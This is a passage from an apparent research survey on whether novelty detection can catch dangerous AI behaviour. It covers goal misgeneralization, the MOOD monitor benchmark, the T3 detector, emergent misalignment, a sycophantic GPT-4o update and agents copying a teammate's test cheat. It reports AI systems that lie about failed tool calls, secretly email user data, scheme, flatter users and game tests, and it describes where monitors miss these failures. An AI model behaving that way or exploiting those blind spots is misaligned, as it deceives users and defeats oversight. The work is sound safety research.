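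In three environments, ordinary methods came close to the best available policy. In one, where the agent had to cross a gap in a field of lava, it was confident on safe ground but uncertain near the edge. In another, a climbing game, its uncertainty separated difficult but familiar obstacles from new kinds of gaps. Asking for help seems to work well when the agent is unsure in the same places where it is in danger. In the robot tasks, no ordinary method came close to the best available policy.

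These results are only partly about wrong goals. *YRC-Bench* includes CoinRun, but its test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and the coin stays in its usual place. The agent may fail there because it lacks skill, which is more likely than a wrong goal to make it uncertain. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated novelty detector in the comparison, and the researchers used its default settings, so another detector might do better.

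### Asking once about the goal

Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent check its goal with a person. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and compared what it recorded with its training data. It then produced two hypotheses about what was rewarded, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, a choice that provides one bit of information.

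After further practice with the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A cautious version, which received no answer and pursued the average of the two rewards, reached 65.4%. These results support looking for ambiguity instead of novelty, but they are hard to check because the method is proprietary. The agent also had to explore the new levels before anyone had told it what to do there, which could cause harm in a dangerous environment.

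### More varied training

Developers can also try to prevent the failure by removing the ambiguity from the training data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and raising the percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so it learned to value shields too much. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

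A little variety in training does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, playing as a mouse in a maze, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position during training, the agent still relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare counterexamples may fail. Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that a policy π earns in level θ. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

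G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and lies in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner and misses the cheese elsewhere earns 0.99 on average, so its average regret is 0.01. If training stops once average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. But in levels with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's regret is 1. Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's regret on the levels where that regret is highest, so this mouse would not meet its criterion.

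Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training comes within ε of this objective, the resulting policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level, but a slightly weaker result holds when it doesn't.

In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. The researchers tested this in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest method, which could also edit levels and knew the exact regret, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did.

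Developers usually have to estimate regret, and the estimate can be wrong. One estimate subtracts the agent's recent score from its highest score so far on the level. If the best possible score is 3 but the agent has never scored more than 1, a recent score of 1 gives an estimated regret of 0 when the true regret is 2. In the most complex game, where the agent collected keys to open chests, this estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary training.

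The method also needs levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior, or a way to create them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. For the coffee robot, developers would need a simulator that can produce vases and a reward that reflects what people think of broken ones. They would not need to know in advance which wrong goal the robot might learn. Minimax regret can therefore reduce the number of situations in which an agent needs a detector, but it offers no guarantee for situations that the simulator can't produce.

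Another possibility is to predict the learned goal from an agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, which gave over 100 training histories. Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

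The agents did not behave erratically in these new conditions. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

If object A scores 2 and object B scores 1, the model predicts that the agent will choose A about 73% of the time. With scores fitted to some of the pairs, the model predicted which object agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Developers who use later training to correct an agent's goal therefore can't assume that it has removed the earlier one.

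Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. Developers could use a method like this to look for bad choices before release instead of waiting for a novelty detector to flag an input. But they would have to list the features that might matter, such as colour and shape, and a feature missing from the list could still drive behaviour. The study covered one network design, one training method and one kind of maze.

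### From games to language models

Plaut wrote in 2026 that he knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, though Shah and colleagues had described a few examples. In one, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked "What's 6?" before answering. It seemed to have learned the goal of asking at least one question. The input 6 + 2 is new compared with the ten samples, but a detector that compared inputs with the pretraining text would probably not flag it.

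The ambiguity behind the CoinRun failure also arises outside games, as with the coffee robot and the vase. The coin's absence from the features may be more specific to these agents, whose networks learned from scratch to earn one narrow reward. A language model is pretrained on a vast range of text, so its features probably preserve much more of its input. A detector would still have to give the right detail enough weight, which Deep SVDD failed to do even when the coin was plainly visible.

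## Experiments on language-model monitors and ever broader training data

Researchers can easily tell which levels are new to a CoinRun agent because it learns from one kind of level. Novelty is harder to identify for a large language model, which learns from so much of the written record that almost any input resembles something in it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors, so a misspelt word is almost certainly new to it. Developers of large models have to choose what to compare inputs with, then test whether dangerous conversations look unusual in that comparison.

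### Unfamiliar compared with what?

A detector could compare a conversation with the pretraining text, with the post-training examples, or with recent use. Suppose an assistant had nearly all its post-training in English and most of its users write in English. The three comparisons might then give these results:

| Conversation | Pretraining text | Post-training examples | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
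| A joke in Swahili | Familiar | New | New |
| An error from a tool that never failed in post-training but has failed all month | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| A coded jailbreak that thousands of users have copied this month | New | New | Familiar |
| A dangerous request that developers trained the model to refuse but users rarely make | Familiar | Familiar | New |

Comparing inputs with pretraining text would flag the fewest, mainly garbled text, invented codes and some recent events. Post-training examples suit the safety argument better because the model learned from them which behaviour its developers want. But there are far fewer of them, and much harmless conversation does not resemble them. Comparing inputs with recent use reveals sudden changes, such as the arrival of a new group of users, but an attack stops looking new once enough people have tried it.

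Outsiders usually can't make the first comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Even developers with access may find the data too large to summarise. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the average activations over the training data with an estimate calculated from the model's output weights. On commonsense questions, a score based on this estimate separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 66%, compared with 63% for perplexity. Such a score is a useful measure of how unsure the model is about its next word, but it no longer indicates whether the input was in the training data.

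Broad training data also make it hard to tell which tasks are new to a model. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training corpus of Olmo, an open language model, for reworded equivalents of test problems. The corpus contained equivalents of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two sets of programming problems. A search for matching text would have missed them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP handles drawings and other renditions of objects well, but a version trained only on natural photographs was much less reliable on them.

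Some things, such as events after training, remain new however much text a model learns from. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that a model can do well on held-back data from its training period and still fail on later data. Words can also change meaning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A sentence with that word may look ordinary to a detector because only the word's meaning has changed. Developers can also change the task while the text stays familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the task rule, the tool interface and the safety policy among the things that can differ from pretraining.

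Familiar parts can also form new combinations. In one experiment from *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned several simple skills separately, with irrelevant text inserted into about half of the training prompts. It performed each skill perfectly alone, but when it had to combine two, its median accuracy was 0%, and no pair reached 10%. Larger models with more varied training may combine skills much better, but *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that good results are hard to interpret when the training data are unknown, because those data may have included the combination.

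### The MOOD benchmark

Commercial guard models are trained on vast collections of known failures, so researchers can't easily find a failure that is new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead trained their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), judges whether a failure is new relative to the post-training data. The underlying models' pretraining data may have included similar failures, but the guard models were given no labelled examples of them.

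The guard models' training set contains about 85,000 conversations. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an assistant, and had a language model write replies with different levels of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each reply was, and the researchers used its scores to divide the conversations into safe and unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure for the tests:

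- jailbreaks, such as a request for help with sabotage written in a simple code
- function-calling deception with missing tools, where the assistant pretends to have a tool or claims that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool use, where the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing a user's data to someone when asked whether 17 is prime
- insecure code, taken from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on such code leads to wider misbehaviour
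- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to conceal it
- extreme sycophancy, where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- controlling replies, which subtly steer the user towards harmful actions.

The first four have prompts unlike those in training, while the last three have familiar kinds of prompts and only the replies are new. To check that the failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each one in samples of the data. For each failure, the model found the relevant feature in at least 93% of the test conversations and at most 8% of the training conversations. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to the model's mistakes.

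The researchers tested four kinds of detector. An ensemble of five guard models used the highest of the five risk scores. A perplexity detector used a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. A Mahalanobis detector measured how far the guard model's activations were from those for safe conversations. For the fourth detector, the researchers prompted a model trained to follow instructions to estimate how certain it was that a conversation met a set of written rules.

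Each monitor's threshold let it flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. To add a novelty detector to the guard model, Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures did not affect the choice. They also adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms on familiar safe conversations at 1%, so adding a detector did not increase them.

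With Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance gave the best average recall:

| Test conversations | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
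| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Novelty detection clearly helped with jailbreaks and scheming, but it made almost no difference for the three failures that the guard model was worst at detecting.

The other two kinds of detector did worse. The ensemble averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because its five members gave very similar scores. Adding the model's stated certainty raised the guard model's average to 41.2%, but stated certainty alone reached only 10.3%.

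The benefit also depended on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 50.2%. At 0.5%, recall rose only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A service with so many users that it needs a very strict threshold may therefore gain little.

### How a small anomaly gets lost

The perplexity detector averages over the whole conversation, so a few surprising words have little effect. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/5, for a perplexity of 5. If five of those tokens each had a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity would rise only to about 5.3. If a flattering reply included 100 tokens that each had a probability of 1/50, it would rise to about 7.9.

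In one MOOD example, a user asks for a playlist, a tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Each sentence is ordinary on its own, so the only sign of deception is the mismatch between the assistant's claim and the error message, which affects few tokens. Sycophantic replies are easier to detect because unusual praise runs through much of the text.

Code may also escape detection more easily because it follows strict conventions. A model pretrained on a lot of code may predict it easily, whether or not it is secure. Code would then have low perplexity in a comparison with safe chat, even though the chat examples contained little like it.

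Averaging activations can cause the same problem. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them, even though no token in the unfamiliar texts is near a familiar one.

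Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average with weighted averages that can concentrate on particular tokens. They tested this on a model trained to summarise one broadcaster's news, with texts from other sources as unfamiliar inputs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar texts, their method accepted 4.7% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 27.8% for Deep SVDD. The improvement was much smaller on a translation task, where their method accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts and the best earlier method accepted 77.1%. These tests involved changes of source and subject, which are probably easier to detect than a false claim about a tool.

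MOOD's Mahalanobis detector uses the activations at the last token, which worked better than averaging over tokens in the researchers' comparison. But a guard model's activations may omit differences that don't help it separate safe from unsafe training conversations, much as the CoinRun agent's features seem to have omitted the coin. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, so they didn't look very new.

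The detector brought the largest relative improvement on insecure code and deceptive function calls, which lay further from the line. The absolute improvement was still small. For insecure code, recall rose from 0% to 3.2%. Evidently, a category can look different on a plot of many conversations even though most of its individual conversations don't pass a strict threshold.

### A harmless change of language

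MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised this to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%. The combination of both detectors flagged 97.8% of these harmless conversations but only 0.6% of the conversations with insecure code, so in these two cases its flags had little to do with danger.

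Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal for the Mahalanobis detector. The share it flagged fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe tests stayed at 44.8%. They see this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that a new kind of conversation is harmless.

If 50 new kinds of harmless conversation appeared each month and each needed 20 examples, reviewers would have to check 1,000 conversations a month. That looks affordable for a large company, although it would need reviewers who understand each new language, tool or subject.

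A more worrying interpretation is that every repair makes the detector more permissive. Suppose some activation has a variance of 1, so a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If new examples increase the variance to 4, the same deviation adds only 4. The reduction is the same for harmless and harmful conversations that deviate in this way.

After the repair, safety in Swahili depends more heavily on the guard model, which had no labelled Swahili examples in its training. It may still recognise harmful requests in Swahili, because its base model has some ability in many languages. But MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the stable average recall was measured on failures in other settings and doesn't show whether the guard model can catch harmful requests in Swahili. The factory robot that trained on each new scene until it could leave the building had a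 similar weakness.

Developers could respond by adding both safe and unsafe Swahili examples to the guard model's training data. This would be a better fix, but it takes more work than collecting 20 safe conversations, and someone has to know what harm looks like in the new setting.

### More varied training and larger models

If developers keep adding known failures to the training data, a guard model might learn a general concept of misbehaviour, making a novelty detector unnecessary. Varying the coin's position during training had a similar effect on CoinRun agents. To test whether this works for guard models, Feng and colleagues added some of MOOD's held-out failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest.

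Some of these failures resemble each other. Training on hidden tool use raised recall for missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, probably because both involve deceptive function calls. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, the researchers compared two setups for each held-out failure. In the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one of the other failures added to its training data, and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it. In "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model with all six added. If variety itself helps, the single model should do better than the union.

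The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Held-out failure | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied data greatly improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use. It made little difference for most other categories, and for jailbreaks the single model did worse. Detection of scheming improved with all six base models, but detection of hidden tool use improved with only some of them. With one of the largest, the all-but-one model detected only 0.5% of hidden tool use, compared with 3.9% for the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

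This comparison is somewhat unfair to varied training, because each of the six models in the union can flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. Averaged over the seven failures, the all-but-one models still had higher recall, at 51.8% against 47.0% for the union. Adding two novelty detectors to the original guard model gave 39.2%. On average, broader labelled data therefore raised recall more than novelty detection did. Developers can use both, and the novelty detectors did better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling replies.

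Larger guard models also had higher recall, but novelty detection sometimes allowed a smaller model to do as well. In the Qwen2.5 family, the guard model's average recall was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters and 36.0% with 32 billion. With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 36.7%, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

This result did not hold for the Gemma models. With both detectors, the 2-billion-parameter guard model had an average recall of 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter model alone. Average recall with both detectors also fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, almost the same as the larger model's 40.4% without them. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings. All these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and results from two families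 with three sizes each are weak evidence about models of that scale.

### Why *Trust The Typical* got better results

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Trust The Typical*. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts and treats departures from them as possible threats. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into a list of numbers. For each encoder, T3 then takes four measurements, including whether the prompt falls within the region of the safe examples and how densely they surround it. A one-class model learns the normal range of these measurements.

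To catch 95% of the messages in a collection of offensive social-media posts, T3 had to flag 2% of safe prompts, while PolyGuard, a specialised guard model, had to flag 53%. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 16% for T3 and 67% for PolyGuard. T3 also runs fast enough to check text while a language model is still writing it, adding 1.5% to 6% to the generation time in the researchers' tests.

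Most of these tests are easier than MOOD because the safe and harmful prompts come from different collections. The safe prompts are mainly instructions to an assistant, while the offensive messages come from social media, so a detector can succeed partly by recognising the source. T3 identified prompts that broke rules about code with an AUROC above 99%, but the safe prompts it learned from were general, so it might also have given high scores to harmless programming questions.

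T3 recognised harmful prompts about equally well in more than a dozen languages, but a similar doubt remains because the results don't include a false positive rate for harmless prompts in each language. Those rates matter, as MOOD's Swahili test shows, because a detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language would also catch the harmful prompts in it.

T3's advantage shrank or disappeared when harmful and harmless texts were more alike. On XSTest, which contrasts harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, it had to flag more than 80% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues also tested it on replies from HH-RLHF, the source of many of MOOD's prompts, treating the replies people preferred as safe and the ones they rejected as harmful. T3 did no better than chance, and no other method they tried did much better. They attribute this to toxic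 language in the preferred replies and heavy overlap between the two sets.

They do report success on some harder cases. HILL is a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 caught 95% of these while flagging about 4% of safe prompts, though there were only 46 HILL prompts and the safe ones again came from another collection. OR-Bench is a closer comparison because it contains both toxic prompts and safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. After training on 3,500 of the safe prompts, T3 could catch 95% of the toxic ones while flagging 22% of other safe prompts. One version of LlamaGuard did better, flagging 15%.

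T3 also evaluates prompts, but several of MOOD's failures appear only in the assistant's behaviour. For example, a polite request for a playlist is harmless even if the assistant later lies about the playlist. Tint argues more generally in *PROOD* that novelty detectors for language models usually examine only prompts and miss evidence in the replies.

T3 is also harder to use on live traffic because two of its four measurements compare a prompt with others in the same batch, much as Rejectron examines unlabelled test inputs together. In a test with thousands of toxic messages, a toxic message's nearest neighbours are likely to be other toxic messages, with few safe training examples among them. A single dangerous prompt in ordinary traffic might have only distant, harmless neighbours, so its measurements could differ. Without the two batch measurements, T3's false positive rate at 95% recall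 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. Developers would need to test T3 on batches in which harmful prompts are as rare as they expect in use.

### How many alarms would be real?

How useful an alarm is also depends on how rare dangerous conversations are. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, close to MOOD's best average result. In a million conversations, it would catch 45 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of its 10,044 alarms, 45 would be real, or about one in 223. With the guard model's 39% recall and the same false positive rate, about one alarm in 257 would be real.

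A stricter threshold would reduce the reviewers' work but miss more dangerous conversations. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model with the two detectors had 35.5% recall, and about one alarm in 142 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the monitor could flag at most about one in 22,000 harmless conversations.

Harmless novelty would make the figures worse. If 1% of the harmless conversations were in a language the detector had not learned, and it flagged 98% of them, the number of alarms would nearly double and only about one in 440 would be real. The kind of danger matters even more. If all 100 dangerous conversations involved missing tools, a monitor with 0.7% recall would probably catch at most one of them while raising about 10,000 false alarms.

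Such a monitor can still be useful despite these numbers, because another model can review its alarms before people do. Suppose a slower and more capable model reviewed every flagged conversation, dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones. People would then receive about 140 conversations per million, about 40 of them dangerous. A company could easily check that many. But the second model would have to recognise kinds of harm that the guard model had not learned, and it would never receive the 55 dangerous conversations that the first monitor let through.

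## Evidence of harmful behaviour on ordinary-looking inputs

Several of MOOD's failures began with a harmless-looking request, and the danger appeared only in the assistant's reply. Elsewhere, narrow training has led models to give harmful answers to everyday questions, an update led ChatGPT to flatter ordinary users, and coding agents have cheated after reading a teammate's cheat. These cases are evidence against the second premise, that dangerous inputs are unfamiliar, but the strength of that evidence depends on what a detector would have compared the inputs with.

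### Bad code and everyday questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should rule over people.

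GPT-4o continued to answer normally when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code instead of insecure code. It also answered normally after training on insecure code if the requests in the training data said the code was for a computer security class. So flawed code alone did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user.

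OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, though the researchers attribute this to how they generated the data. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for developers to find in training data.

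The size of the effect varies considerably. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle and sensitive to reply length. Ordinary chat in the training data can also suppress it. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, with ordinary chat as half of the data. Only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

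In all these experiments, fine-tuning changed the model but the questions stayed the same. A detector fitted to the original assistant's training data gives a question x the same score s(x) before and after fine-tuning, because neither x nor the reference data has changed. Yet in the GPT-4o experiment, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about 0% to 20%, an increase that no threshold on s(x) could detect.

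A defender of novelty detection could reply that novelty should be measured against the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o's fine-tuning data contained only requests for code, so a question about boredom was far outside it. On this view, emergent misalignment is an ordinary failure to generalise beyond the fine-tuning data, as we would expect from Plaut's argument. Results from the six models fit this view fairly well, since adding ordinary chat to the training data seems to have prevented most of the misalignment.

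This reply doesn't help much in practice. If 10,000 requests arrive in a day and 3,000 are about code, a detector fitted to the fine-tuning data will flag around 7,000. The system would then answer only requests for code, and the code it writes has security flaws. So the first premise, that the system behaves acceptably on familiar inputs, is also false. Novelty detectors that examine the system's outputs might not help either, because they caught almost none of MOOD's insecure code. The model with an 18% rate is a harder case for the defender, because its fine-tuning data did include ordinary chat.

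Bad examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by placing eight examples of harmful advice before each question. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of how the assistant replies, 32% of answers were misaligned if the advice was financial and 34% if it was about sports. When the same advice appeared as documents, the figures were about 1%. A detector might well flag eight pieces of reckless advice, but a score averaged over the prompt would probably be similar for both formats, even though their misalignment rates differ more than thirtyfold.

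Someone can also train a model to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears, and the trigger may be an ordinary word or phrase.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered ordinary users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

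OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could tell something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

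An input detector would have had nothing unusual to flag that weekend, because people were presumably sending the same kinds of messages as before. OpenAI does mention that people had come to ask for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Comparing large batches of messages might have revealed this distribution shift, but it had built up over many months, so detecting it would not have identified the update as the problem.

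A detector that compared the new replies with earlier ones would have had more information. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, so a change in the replies was normal. Some testers noticed the new tone, but OpenAI lacked a way to recognise that the change was harmful, and users' ratings suggested the opposite.

### Cheating after a teammate's example

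In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

Agents working in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission automatically labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, and the instructions always forbade the cheat.

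Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Whether the shared record counts as a novel input depends on what it is compared with. A file of teammates' code and test results is routine in the daily work of agents in teams. A teammate's successful cheat is clearly new compared with tests of agents working alone, so a defender of novelty detection could say that the agents failed because their situation had changed. But a detector that flagged every shared record would also flag records of honest work, which rarely led to cheating.

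To be useful, the detector would have to react to the cheat itself, which might be only a line or two of code. Even this would not be enough to predict what an agent will do. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated when there was nothing to copy. Vaid told some agents working alone that submissions would be accepted if they passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A manager might easily include such a statement in ordinary instructions.

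The effect also lasted after the agents moved to another problem. Agents received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. A detector that scored only the new problem would have found nothing unusual, but one that scored the whole conversation would at least have had the earlier cheat in its input.

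Vaid then planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. When no honest agent posted a warning, cheating reached 30% by the fourth round. A detector refitted to recent submissions at that point would classify cheating as normal. But the cheating did not persist in this setting, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, so cheating may be less common in ordinary work.

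### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Vaid also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. The probe measured how closely the activations resembled those that follow explicit permission to cheat, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for explicit permission. Agents scored 0.49 when they could see an accepted cheat and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that a monitor might find signs of danger in the activations even when the input looks ordinary.

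Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, proposed a general version of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out when people can't check the answer. A standard example is a network that predicts whether a vault's camera will show a diamond. The method has four steps:

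1. Collect trusted cases, in which people are confident that the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the network's internal parts, for its prediction in those cases.
3. When the network makes the same prediction in a new case, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Suppose the network's output is z = a + b, where a comes from parts that track the diamond and b from parts that track objects on the lens. In the trusted cases, a is about 5 and b is about 0. Then a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, so a = 0 and b = 5. The output is still 5, but it now comes from b. If engineers replace b with its usual value of 0, the output drops to 0, whereas the same replacement changes almost nothing in the trusted cases.

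Finding such an explanation for a large network is very hard, so researchers have tested simpler substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes tests done for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers fine-tuned the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another.

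The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the "correct" group, then tested on finding faulty reasoning among hard questions with new names from both groups. They had to ignore two harmless kinds of novelty, the difficulty and the new names, and react only to how the model reached its answer. An earlier version of the test had only two names, one for each kind of reasoning. Most tasks were easier in that version, probably because the detectors could react to the unfamiliar name.

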